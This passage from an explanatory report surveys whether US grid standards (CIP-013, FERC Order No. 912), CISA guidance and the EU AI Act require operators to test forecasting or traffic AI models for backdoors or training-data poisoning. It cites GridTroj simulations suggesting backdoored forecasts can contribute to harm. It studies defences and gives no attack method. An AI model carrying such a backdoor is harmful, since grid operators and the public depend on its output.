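None of the official texts described here requires an operator to test a forecasting model for a backdoor. CISA's guidance comes closest in subject, because it covers predictive models connected to industrial equipment. It recommends that operators ask suppliers for a bill of materials and for details of where their models are hosted, plan for data poisoning, and have specialists regularly attack the system to find weaknesses. The guidance is voluntary and does not name a backdoor test.

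US rules for the high-voltage grid are binding but more general. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC's *Supply Chain Risk Management Reliability Standards* (2018) approved the first version of CIP-013, the standard on supply-chain risk, along with related standards on network access and system configuration changes. These standards don't cover local distribution networks like those in the GridTroj simulations.

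FERC's *Order No. 912* (2025) identified gaps in these standards and directed NERC to submit new or modified ones within 18 months. The order sets the deadline from its date of issue, which makes it 18 March 2027. A FERC summary counts from the date the order took effect, which would add about two months. In slides from May 2026, NERC (2026) describes revisions that would require companies to identify and reassess risks more thoroughly and document their decisions. Each company would still design its own programme, so it could choose whether to audit a forecasting model.

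Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data or pretrained components, as the European Commission's *Article 15* sets out. That passage doesn't prescribe a test, and the duty doesn't yet apply to critical infrastructure. It starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready.

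Most load forecasters will probably fall outside the high-risk category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, lists three conditions for high-risk status. The system must be intended as a safety component, it must serve the operation of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply or road traffic, and the organisation using it must be designated as a critical entity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that a system intended only to optimise performance has no safety function.

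In the European Commission's examples of how it would apply these rules, a system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk if separate systems handle safety. A system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes under human supervision is also not high-risk, because the Commission sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. The Commission still accepts that the system's errors could affect grid stability. GridTroj's results suggest that forecast errors can also contribute to harm indirectly, at least in simulation.

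Traffic systems are regulated more strictly when they act on their own output. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that only analyses traffic flow is not. McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

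Technical standards could eventually define what counts as an adequate defence against poisoning. As of October 2026, the European Parliament's timeline listed only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.
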